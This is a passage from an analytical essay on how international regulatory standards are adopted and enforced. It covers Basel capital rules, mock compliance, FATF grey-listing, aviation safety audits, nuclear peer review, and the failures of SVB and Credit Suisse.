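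Information-sharing fits the theory least well. Regulators dislike handing over confidential data about their own firms, and Simmons expected little harmonisation. Yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had signed more than ninety agreements with individual foreign counterparts. She concedes she probably underestimated the harm foreign regulators could do by withholding evidence of fraud. The 1995 collapse of the British bank Barings added to the pressure to share information, because its losing positions were split between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka and no single regulator had seen the total. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators signed agreements to share such information.

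This exposes a weakness in the framework. Nobody can accurately measure the harm from a missing rule in advance, so analysts may be tempted to decide how large the harm was after seeing what governments did.

### What countries leave out

A jurisdiction that adopts Basel II may adopt very little of it. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight. They used surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, a training body in Basel, to see which components 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee had put into force by 2015.

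| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with at least one component | 71 | 41 |
| Average number of components adopted | 3.5 of 10 | 1.3 of 8 |
| Widely adopted | Basic rules for credit risk and operational risk | New definition of capital (34 jurisdictions), capital conservation buffer (24) |
| Rarely adopted | Internal models (19 jurisdictions) | Rules on the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract defaults (10) |

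The size of a country's financial sector, measured by credit to private borrowers as a share of GDP, was the most reliable predictor of how much of the Basel standards it adopted. The analysis used 2008 data on 115 countries for Basel II and the 2015 data for Basel III. Countries where this share was about 39 percentage points higher had adopted roughly two more components of Basel II. Countries with at least one bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II and 0.76 more of Basel III than similar countries without one, which fits the explanation that banks want access to foreign markets.

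The amount of capital that banks already held made no difference to adoption of the Basel standards. The cost of raising more was therefore probably not the main obstacle, and many banks in developing countries already hold more than Basel requires. Jones and Zeitz consider complexity a bigger obstacle. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600. Jones and Zeitz found no link between adoption and the number of supervisors per bank, which seems to be evidence against this explanation, but the staffing data were poor, with China reporting 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand seven.

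The surveys were voluntary, and regulators who had implemented more may have been more likely to answer, so true adoption could be even lower. The data were also too sparse to test all the explanations together, so Jones and Zeitz mostly tested them one at a time alongside the size of the financial sector. Their results therefore cannot separate the effects of features that usually occur together in richer economies.

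### Do the rules suit poorer countries?

*Basel Standards and Developing Countries* (Beck, Dafe and colleagues, 2018), like Ortino, argues that Basel rules often suit poorer countries badly. Large banks in rich countries are vulnerable to complex financial products and to each other's failures, while the main danger to banks in a low-income country may be a fall in the price of its exports. Basel II's standard method relies on credit ratings, which most companies in such a country don't have. Without ratings, the risk weights are almost the same as in Basel I, so the regulator gains little from the extra work. Basel III's Net Stable Funding Ratio could even do harm by discouraging long-term loans where companies have few other sources of long-term finance.

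The usual reply is that a country can adopt only the parts it needs. Basel II includes a simplified method close to Basel I, and several parts of Basel III, such as the leverage ratio and the new definition of capital, are fairly easy to apply. Many regulators do choose selectively, and the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and developing countries* describes them as typically preferring the simpler methods. Ethiopia's supervisors, short of staff and money, stayed with Basel I.

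But choosing the right parts of a standard also takes expertise. According to a World Bank report cited by Jones and Zeitz, some small or poor countries had not thought through their options and adopted rules too complex for their financial systems. Some parts also depend on others. Bahrain and Peru allowed banks to use internal models without adopting Basel II's rules on stronger supervision, which experts consider a precondition for relying on models. And a country under pressure to adopt a standard has reason to choose the parts that foreigners can see, which may not be the parts its own banks need. Selective adoption therefore works best for a regulator who knows the local risks well and can accept looking less modern than the neighbours.

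The benefits are also uncertain. The Committee's Core Principles, which set out general requirements for bank supervision, are now the minimum standard worldwide. There is surprisingly little evidence that following them makes banking systems more stable, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*. An agency with a few dozen staff should therefore consider what else those people could do with the time that implementation would take.

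### Mock compliance

A country can also adopt a standard on paper and leave practice unchanged. After the 1997–98 crisis, most East Asian governments promised to adopt international financial standards, and Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, examined how far they kept that promise. He describes four points at which compliance can fail. The legislature may refuse to pass the new rules. The government may pass them but hold back from enforcing them, which he calls regulatory forbearance. Supervisors may lack the skill or honesty to apply them. Companies may disobey them.

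Forbearance can hide a bank's breach of the 8 percent capital rule while the rule remains in force. Suppose a bank has 100 million of loans, all with a risk weight of 100 percent, and 10 million of capital. Borrowers stop paying on 12 million of the loans, and the bank will recover only half of that. If it recognizes the 6 million loss, it has 4 million of capital against 94 million of loans, and its ratio falls from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent. If the supervisor lets it treat the loans as sound, it continues to report 10 percent.

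Walter predicts the widest gap between formal adoption and actual compliance where a standard is costly for local firms and hard for outsiders to check. A severe crisis widens the gap further, because foreigners demand reform just when banks can least afford it. To test this, he compared an IMF standard for publishing economic data, which costs firms little and can be checked by anyone on a website, with international accounting standards, which are costly to apply and hard to check. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met the data standard and none had fully adopted the accounting ones. This only partly supports the prediction. The standards differ in both cost and ease of checking, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. It also shows governments declining to adopt a standard, rather than adopting it and only pretending to comply.

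His figures on bank capital are more relevant. They compare the average capital ratio that a country's main banks reported in early 2002 with Moody's ratings, from A to E, of its banks' financial strength a year later.

| Country or territory | Reported capital ratio | Moody's strength rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
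| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

Indonesian banks reported much more capital than American ones but had the worst rating in the table. Moody's also considers profits and management, so a low grade does not prove that a capital ratio is false. Indonesia's government had recapitalized its banks with state bonds, which had a zero risk weight and raised the ratio without making the banks' other lending safer. But these ratings were designed to exclude any expected government rescue, so they are better evidence than the high grades Moody's gave Japanese banks in the 1980s.

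Walter's 2008 book examined compliance with international standards for banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, and both in Malaysia and South Korea. It found varying degrees of "mock" compliance. The depth of the Asian financial crisis and the family ownership of many firms had made real compliance expensive for business and politically difficult for governments.

An assessor who suspects mock compliance can look for several signs:

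- Banks report healthy ratios while independent measures of their strength are poor.
- Insolvent banks stay open, or the government relaxes the rules on bad loans "temporarily" just as many loans go bad.
- Supervisors find breaches, such as too much lending to one borrower, and penalize nobody.
- The agency lacks the staff, money or legal power to act. In francophone West Africa, Jones and Zeitz note, the regional banking commission was too weak to enforce corrections.
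- The government refuses outside assessments or won't publish them.

None of these is proof. For example, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia had published none of the IMF's reports on their compliance with standards by February 2004, but neither had Singapore, whose banks Moody's rated as highly as American ones.

It is also hard to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to enforce a rule. A government that promised reforms in return for an IMF loan has a strong incentive to blame its bureaucracy if the reforms aren't carried out. The assessor still has to find the cause, because training and money can help a weak agency but won't do much if ministers have told it not to enforce the rule.

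## Checking compliance and making non-compliance costly

A government that has adopted a standard may still do better by not applying it. Whether it complies depends, roughly, on three quantities: the chance p that others detect a departure, the loss L that the country suffers if they do, and the gain G from departing. A government that weighs only these will comply when

p × L > G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 100 million by relaxing a rule and lose 400 million if caught. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected loss is 80 million, so the government relaxes the rule. If better monitoring raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected loss is 120 million and the government complies. But if being caught cost only 50 million, better monitoring would not help, because the country would gain by relaxing the rule even if detection were certain.

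The expected loss also depends on whether other countries are willing to impose it. If there is only an even chance that they will act on a departure they have detected, the expected loss drops from 120 million to 60 million. Penalties also cannot make a country comply if it lacks the trained staff to do so.

### Grading a country's bank rules

The Basel Committee set up its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012. One part of the programme uses members' own reports to track whether they adopt standards on time. According to the committee, as of March 2026 about 75 percent of member jurisdictions had put the outstanding parts of Basel III into force or were about to.

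The other part is a peer review of the rules themselves, which takes about a year under the Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The country first assesses itself. A team of experts from other members, led by a senior official, then compares its rules with the Basel text line by line. Where they find a gap, they estimate how much it changes capital ratios at a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets. Three or four other people review the draft, and the full Committee approves the report. The country can fix problems by changing its rules until almost three months before publication.

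The team grades each component of the rules, and then the country as a whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In October 2025 the Basel Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant" for clarity, though the new name also sounds milder.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its assessments of the EU and the United States on the same day. For the EU report, *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), Mark Zelmer of Canada's bank supervisor led six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They estimated the effect of each gap between the EU's rules and Basel III on a sample of 20 banks. The EU had to show that a gap did not matter, and it generally could not offset one by being stricter elsewhere.

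The worst gap concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A bank can lose money on a derivative when the other party becomes less creditworthy, even if that party never defaults. Basel III requires capital against this risk, but the EU exempted trades with certain customers. The team also objected to the EU's capital discount for loans to small and medium-sized firms. Another problem was that banks using internal models could permanently keep the standard risk weights for some assets, such as government bonds.

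The grades in the table come from two 2014 Basel Committee reports, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Components assessed | 14 | 13 |
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 (internal models for credit risk) | 2 (securitisation, standard method for trading risk) |
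| Non-compliant | 1 (counterparty risk in derivatives) | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU had one more compliant component than the United States but a lower overall grade, because the grade reflects how much the gaps matter. A jurisdiction is largely compliant if it misses only minor provisions and the gaps have limited effects on financial stability and fair competition. It is materially non-compliant if it misses key provisions.

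The EU's authorities praised the review but declined to act on its main finding. They replied that changing the law on derivatives was hard to justify while the Committee was revising the same requirement. *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (The Global Treasurer, 2014) reports the credit rating agency's view that fixing all the major problems would mean amending the Capital Requirements Regulation. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, urged the European Central Bank to do what it could as a supervisor in the meantime. But lawmakers kept both the exemption and the discount, even in the reform that took effect in January 2025. No other country shut out European banks because of them. The United States kept credit ratings out of its rules, as Congress had ordered, and has since proposed larger departures from Basel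 III.

The programme seems to work better on smaller problems. The EU fixed several of the problems the team first found while the assessment was still under way, and the Basel Committee reports that many other jurisdictions amended their rules after being assessed. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) lists Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada among the jurisdictions the Committee had found compliant.

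The teams examine only the written rules, not how supervisors behave or whether banks obey, so a country practising mock compliance could get the top grade. The IMF and the World Bank assess supervision separately. A low grade also doesn't prove that a country's banks are in danger. By the EU's own account, every bank in its sample was still well capitalised after correcting for the gaps.

### Refusing a licence

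Losing access to a large market harms a country much more than a bad grade does. In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had hidden enormous frauds. The bank had its legal home in Luxembourg and its headquarters in London, and no single supervisor could see its whole business. Congress responded that December by passing the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Before a foreign bank can open a branch in the United States, the Federal Reserve must find that the bank's home authorities supervise its worldwide operations as a whole. The Federal Reserve can also close an existing branch if the home country doesn't meet this standard.

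Chinese banks show how much this can matter. None won approval for a new American branch under the act until China Merchants Bank did in 2007. By then, an amendment had allowed the Federal Reserve to admit a bank whose home authorities were still working towards full supervision. It was 2012 before the Federal Reserve accepted that a Chinese bank met the full standard.

The United States imposes this penalty under its own law, so it doesn't need other countries to join in. But the act tests the general quality of supervision, so a country could fail to follow a particular Basel rule and still pass. It also puts no direct pressure on a country whose banks have no plans to expand to America.

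### Listing countries that tolerate money laundering

Unlike the Basel Committee, FATF examines practice as well as law. In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other countries and international bodies rate how well a country's laws meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations. They also visit the country to judge how far it achieves 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting launderers and confiscating their profits.

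Poor results can put a country on a public list. In the fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2014, a country faced a special review if it met any of these conditions:

- It was non-compliant or only partially compliant with at least 20 of the 40 recommendations.
- It had one of those two ratings on at least three of six especially important recommendations, including those on making money laundering and terrorist financing crimes.
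- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness was low on at least six outcomes.

The country then usually had a year to improve. If it made too little progress but committed to an action plan, FATF placed it on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The black list is for countries that have done too little and are not cooperating. FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against these countries, such as restricting financial dealings with them. According to the political scientist Julia Morse, it has really done this only with Iran and North Korea.

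The grey list carries no sanctions, so most of its effect comes from how banks respond to it. Regulators require banks to know who their customers are and to check the risky ones more carefully. In 2021 regulators imposed fines of close to $2 billion for failures to control money laundering. A bank has to decide which countries are risky, and it can easily add FATF's list to a statistical model. Customers in a listed country then face more questions, longer delays and higher fees. Some foreign banks stop serving the country because it earns them too little to justify the risk. The country's own banks then ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do.

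Morse gives the Philippines as an example. Lending by foreign banks barely changed when FATF first put the country on its grey list, but it dropped sharply once FATF threatened a more serious listing. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos working abroad, and the companies that handle these payments lobbied for new laws.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that such pressure significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries passed these laws after FATF began its current listing process in 2010. To test whether banks drove the change, she used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 to compare cross-border lending to a country's banks when the country was listed and when it was not. Listing was associated with a fall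 of about 14 percent in this lending. In her talk, Morse says that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 had them about six years later.

That increase doesn't show how much the list contributed, because FATF was also evaluating and advising countries it never listed, and the listed countries had the most to fix. The result on lending isn't robust either. Missing data on inflation, debt and other controls left only 656 quarterly observations, from ten countries. In a simpler comparison that includes the other countries and has 2,680 observations, the fall is only 2 or 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Wider data also show no reliable fall in foreign investment or World Bank aid. Banks consult many lists besides FATF's and can buy detailed profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from a listing.

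But a listing could change laws even if it did no financial harm. L in the compliance condition is the loss a government expects, so a finance minister who believes banks will leave has a reason to act before they do. The risk for FATF is that governments may eventually notice if the harm doesn't come.

More recent research suggests that the harm is real. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used two methods to isolate the effect of grey-listing. They first compared flows around a listing with what a statistical model would predict from domestic and foreign economic conditions, and found that banking and capital inflows were lower by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They then looked for a sudden break when FATF published its decision, since most other influences change more gradually, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less.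 After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what it had lost, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a 2016 study of SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. It found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. Two kinds of data therefore point to a fall in incoming money, so some cost is likely, though its size is uncertain and probably varies over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds that listing was associated with harm mainly between 2008 and 2015. In later years, listing sometimes coincided with improvements, such as fewer bad loans, perhaps because from February 2016 FATF added only countries that had already committed to a plan.

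It is even less clear that the new laws reduce crime. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports a preliminary finding that terrorism was still increasing in countries three years after FATF listed them. It might have increased faster without the reforms, so this doesn't prove that they failed. But a government that wants to leave the list needs to satisfy FATF's evaluators, and passing a new law is an easier way to do that than reducing the number of attacks.

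### Rating other countries' aviation regulators

ICAO audits governments because an airline's safety depends partly on the regulator that licenses its pilots and inspects its aircraft. These mandatory audits began in 1999 and cover several areas, including whether a country has proper aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a system for fixing the problems they find. When a country lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum requirements, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and notify every other member.

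Other countries can act on that notice. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, but only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. An audit can therefore give a country grounds to refuse another's airlines, which is a stronger means of pressure than any that comes with a Basel grade.

The United States supplements ICAO's audits with its own checks. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It puts them in Category 1 if they meet ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if they don't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing flights but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't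 sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI borrow from this design.

The FAA downgraded Mexico from Category 1 in May 2021. Aeroméxico and its low-cost competitors could not open new American routes as travel recovered from the pandemic, while American airlines could still expand in the same market. Mexico hired and trained inspectors and amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored the Category 1 rating in September 2023.

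Thailand took much longer. ICAO declared a significant safety concern in June 2015, after an audit found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new Thai flights that spring, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their licences. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the rating until 2025. Both cases suggest that governments respond to the threat, though they can't show how many accidents it has prevented.

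Non-compliance is easier to detect in aviation than in banking because auditors can count inspectors and read their reports. Punishment also does less harm to the country imposing it. If the FAA freezes a foreign airline's expansion, American travellers may pay somewhat more, but American airlines gain customers. That gain gives critics a reason to suspect the FAA of protectionism, though ICAO's separate audits provide some check.

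### Nuclear operators as each other's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses could be ruined by an accident there.

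Nuclear plant owners have good reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and Germany decided to do the same after Fukushima in 2011, although both accidents happened elsewhere. American owners also share the cost of an accident. If the damage exceeds the insurance on the plant where it happened, every owner must contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million for each reactor it owns. The utilities' mutual insurance company uses INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade costs an owner money even if no accident follows.

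Inspectors who run similar plants are more likely to detect non-compliance, and other utilities want to penalise a weak operator because its failure would hurt them. Banks can also suffer when a competitor collapses, but a bank that takes too much risk may look very profitable for years, which tempts others to copy it.

Pressure from colleagues has limits. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes one case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board and blamed its senior managers. His letter helped to remove the two top executives soon afterwards, but he sent it only after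 a regulator with legal powers had closed the plant.

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. It sends teams to inspect members' plants and keeps the reports confidential, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes but stops outsiders from checking whether operators correct them. WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member, and after the accident there, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover preparations for severe accidents.

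### When does soft law hold?

The four systems raise the cost of departing from a standard in different ways.

| Field | How others detect a departure | What it costs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Line-by-line review of the rules | A poor grade, and possibly a refused branch | Assessors don't check practice |
| Money laundering | Review of laws and visits to test results | Costlier payments and less money coming in | New laws may not reduce crime |
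| Aviation | Audits of regulators by ICAO and the FAA | No new routes to the United States, or refusal elsewhere | Little pressure on countries whose airlines stay at home |
| Nuclear power | Inspections by other operators | Pressure from colleagues, higher premiums | Results are secret, and peers cannot close a plant |

Chris Brummer, a law professor, argues in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (2012) that non-binding financial standards are more coercive than they look. A country that departs from one may lose standing with other regulators. Investors may charge it more for capital, and international institutions may attach conditions to its loans or exclude it from membership. On this view, the lack of a treaty matters much less than whether markets and institutions punish departures.

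Pierre-Hugues Verdier is more sceptical. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he argues that regulators put national interests first because they answer to their own governments. Their networks work well when everyone wants the same rule, but when interests conflict, members have weak means of monitoring each other and punishing broken promises. In banking, Ortino reports a widespread belief among academics and regulators that enforcement is the Basel Committee's greatest institutional failing.

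Brummer's view fits Mexico's aviation reforms and, if the newer estimates are right, the grey list. Verdier's view fits the EU's response to its 2014 grade. I expect the outcome to depend mostly on whether someone gains by imposing the penalty.

A bank that avoids a listed country reduces its own risk of a fine, and the FAA protects American passengers when it freezes a route. No country had a comparable reason to shut out European banks over an exemption for derivatives, because that would have disrupted its own markets and invited retaliation.

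### Why large markets can ignore the penalties

All these forms of pressure work best on countries that need something from others. By December 2014 the Basel Committee had assessed the home jurisdictions of all thirty banks that regulators considered most important to the world's financial system. According to the World Economic Forum, 14 of the banks were based in the EU and eight in the United States. The two jurisdictions with the worst findings in the 2014 reports were therefore home to 22 of the thirty banks, and neither faced visible consequences.

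The United States has similar freedom with money-laundering rules. In 2016 FATF's evaluators rated it non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic ones. A small offshore centre that did this would risk losing its links to foreign banks. Foreign banks can hardly cut off the United States, because they need American banks to make payments in dollars.

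Small countries can follow the rules more closely than the countries that wrote them. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Firms in tax havens were more likely to demand proper proof of identity than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

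In October 2024 FATF tried to shift some of the burden by deciding to concentrate its listing reviews on its own members, on high-income countries, and on countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The least developed countries now usually get two years to improve before a review. These changes make FATF more likely to examine a rich country, but they don't increase what that country would lose by being listed.

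The EU made Lithuania promise to close its two Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of membership, and Lithuania shut the second at the end of 2009. Russia, which was not seeking to join, kept running reactors of the same type. Size alone doesn't explain such differences. Mexico has a large economy, but its airlines depend heavily on flights to the United States.

Other countries can still put pressure on a dominant regulator if enough of them act at once. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second fatal crash of that model in five months. China grounded the model the next day, and dozens of other countries soon followed while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence. Each of these countries could protect its own passengers by closing its airspace to the plane, so they did not need to negotiate a joint penalty.

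## Judging results, revising the standard and handling a major state's departure

Regulators who call a standard a success may mean that countries adopted it, that banks changed their behaviour, or that banking became safer. Each claim needs its own evidence. Anyone can check adoption by reading national laws. Banks' accounts show whether they hold more capital, but not why. Safety is the hardest to measure because large banks rarely fail, so a decade without failures may mean only that nothing has tested the banks.

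### Capital ratios after 1988

Most of the world copied the 1988 accord within a few years, and banks' capital rose too. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson and colleagues, 1999), a working paper for the Basel Committee, reports that the average capital ratio of large G10 banks went from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise the accord caused, because other changes also encouraged banks to raise their ratios or made it easier. In 1991 Congress ordered American regulators to restrict or close banks whose capital fell below set levels. Investors had become warier after the debt crisis, and a share boom had let Japanese banks raise money cheaply. So many countries had copied the accord that researchers had few good comparison banks outside it. The next best method is to compare weak and strong banks in the same country. Weak banks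 generally raised their ratios faster, as they would if the rule worked, but they might have done the same if investors had lost confidence in them.

A bank can also improve its ratio without raising capital. If it has 8 million of capital and 100 million of company loans, its ratio is 8 percent. If it replaces 20 million of the loans with government bonds, which carry a zero weight, the ratio becomes 10 percent. American banks moved from business loans into government bonds in the early 1990s, though a recession had also reduced the demand for loans. Other banks were learning to pick the riskier assets among those with the same weight. A higher average ratio in 1996 is therefore weak evidence that banks had become safer.

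### Sound on paper in 2007 and 2008

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got permission to use internal models at the end of June 2007. Its required capital fell so much that it raised its dividend by 30 percent in July. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Christopher Cox, the head of the American securities regulator, wrote to the Basel Committee's chairman and blamed "a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital". That September, Lehman Brothers reported a tier 1 ratio of about 11 percent five days before it filed for bankruptcy.

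Cox had a point, because all three firms relied on short-term borrowing and the Basel accords set no minimum for liquidity. But lenders had good reason to lose confidence, since they could learn little from the reported ratios about the losses to come, particularly on mortgage securities. *Bank Capital* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2013) found that large banks with more capital lost less of their stock market value during the crisis, and that a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted these losses better than the risk-weighted ratio. So capital helped, but the Committee's measure of it hid some of the differences between banks.

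*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) covers 17 rich countries since 1870. Countries whose banks had more capital did not have fewer banking crises, but their economies recovered faster afterwards. If that is right, counting crises is a poor way to judge a capital standard, and measuring the damage they do is better.

### The Committee's verdict on Basel III

In December 2022, the Basel Committee published *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms*. It covered the reforms already in force, which did not include the output floor. The Committee looked at whether the banks most affected by the new requirements had improved most, and also used market indicators of risk, such as the price of insurance against a bank's default.

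They concluded that banks had become more resilient, especially those the reforms affected most, and found no considerable evidence that the reforms had made lending or raising capital more expensive. In the Committee's monitoring data, common equity at large international banks rose from about 7 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets between 2011 and 2021. Tier 1 capital rose from about 3.5 to about 6 percent of total exposures over the same period. Banks can't have produced the second increase by understating their risk weights, because total exposures aren't risk-weighted.

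This evidence is better than the evidence for the 1988 accord, but the Committee was evaluating its own work. The pandemic, the main shock of the period, was also an incomplete test because governments supported borrowers and central banks provided cheap funding. A harder test came three months after the evaluation.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022 and a common equity ratio of about 12 percent. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost almost $18 billion in value when interest rates rose. That was more than all its common equity, but hardly any of the loss had reduced its reported capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day, when regulators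 closed the bank.

The United States had exempted banks of SVB's size from some of Basel III. Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and in 2019 regulators freed most of them from Basel III's 30-day liquidity rule, the Liquidity Coverage Ratio. A review of the failure led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, estimated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022. SVB was also allowed to ignore unrealised losses on bonds it might sell when calculating its capital. Basel III counts those losses, and including them would have cut SVB's capital ratio to roughly 10.4 percent.

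So following Basel III in full would have exposed some of the trouble, but SVB would still have looked well capitalised. Most of its losses were on bonds that it said it would hold to maturity, and Basel III doesn't deduct those losses from capital either. The liquidity rule assumes that companies withdraw 25 to 40 percent of most uninsured deposits over 30 days, while SVB's customers tried to withdraw more than 80 percent of all deposits in two days. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses and had 31 warnings open at the bank, about three times as many as at its peers, but Barr's review concluded that the Federal Reserve had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

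Every Basel rule applied to Credit Suisse. At the end of 2022 it reported a common equity ratio of 14.1 percent and a Liquidity Coverage Ratio of 144 percent, against a minimum of 100. Yet customers had withdrawn 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of that year, after a series of scandals and trading losses. Customers began leaving again in March 2023, and the Swiss government arranged a takeover by its rival UBS.

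| | Failure of the standard | Failure of scope | Failure of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SVB** | Losses on bonds held to maturity don't reduce capital, and the liquidity rule assumes slower withdrawals | The United States exempted banks of this size from the liquidity rule and from counting some losses | Supervisors found the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time |
| **Credit Suisse** | The ratios don't show whether a bank can earn a profit or keep its customers | None | Years of warnings and enforcement cases did not change the bank, and the regulator could not impose fines |

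The Swiss regulator had also helped to inflate one of the figures by letting Credit Suisse's parent bank value its subsidiaries generously in 2017, a concession that a parliamentary inquiry criticised in 2024. No amount of capital could have saved Credit Suisse once customers no longer wanted to use it. But more capital at the parent would have made the bank easier to sell or break up, which is why Switzerland responded to the failure with stricter capital rules.

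### What prompts a revision

The Committee has agreed on a major text four times.

| Agreement | What prompted it | First proposal | Agreed | Planned start | Time from proposal to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Debt crisis of 1982, American complaints about foreign rivals | December 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1992 | 5 years |
| Basel II | Banks' ways around Basel I | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2006 | 7½ years |
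| Basel III | Crisis of 2007–2008 | December 2009 | December 2010 | January 2013, complete in 2019 | 3 years, or 9 to completion |
| Final part of Basel III | Distrust of internal models after the same crisis | December 2014 | December 2017 | January 2022, complete in 2027 (both put back a year in the pandemic) | 7 years, or 12 to completion |

Basel II was the only Basel accord that did not follow a crisis in the members' own banks, and the only one that lowered requirements for large banks. The others raised capital requirements, which regulators could do because the public had just seen banks in trouble. The longer regulators took to finish, the more that public support faded. Countries are now changing the last part of Basel III, which was agreed nine years after Lehman's bankruptcy.

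Routine reviews produce smaller changes. The Committee published principles for managing liquidity in September 2008, but only in May 2026 did it agree to consider whether they needed targeted updates (Basel Committee, 2026). That was more than three years after SVB showed how fast depositors can withdraw their money. The Committee was also reviewing parts of its standard on cryptoassets and looking at "window dressing", in which banks shrink temporarily at the end of the year to appear less important to the financial system.

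A standard-setter can prepare for crises even though it can't choose when they happen. If the Committee kept a tested draft ready for each known gap, such as losses on bonds held to maturity, it could use the next crisis to adopt rules instead of starting to design them.

### The American proposals of March 2026

The Economist's *A global fight over banking rules is just getting started* describes the Federal Reserve as dropping the output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. That would be a reversal, because American regulators pressed the floor on reluctant Europeans in 2017. The Federal Reserve's documents show a narrower change.

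On 19 March 2026 American regulators proposed new capital rules for the largest banks. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a memo by Federal Reserve staff, explains that these banks would no longer use internal models for loans or operational risk. For lending, the American rules would therefore rely less on models than Basel III does. A floor on model results has no effect where banks don't use models, so the consultancy Forvis Mazars calls the floor's absence "de facto non-binding" for American firms.

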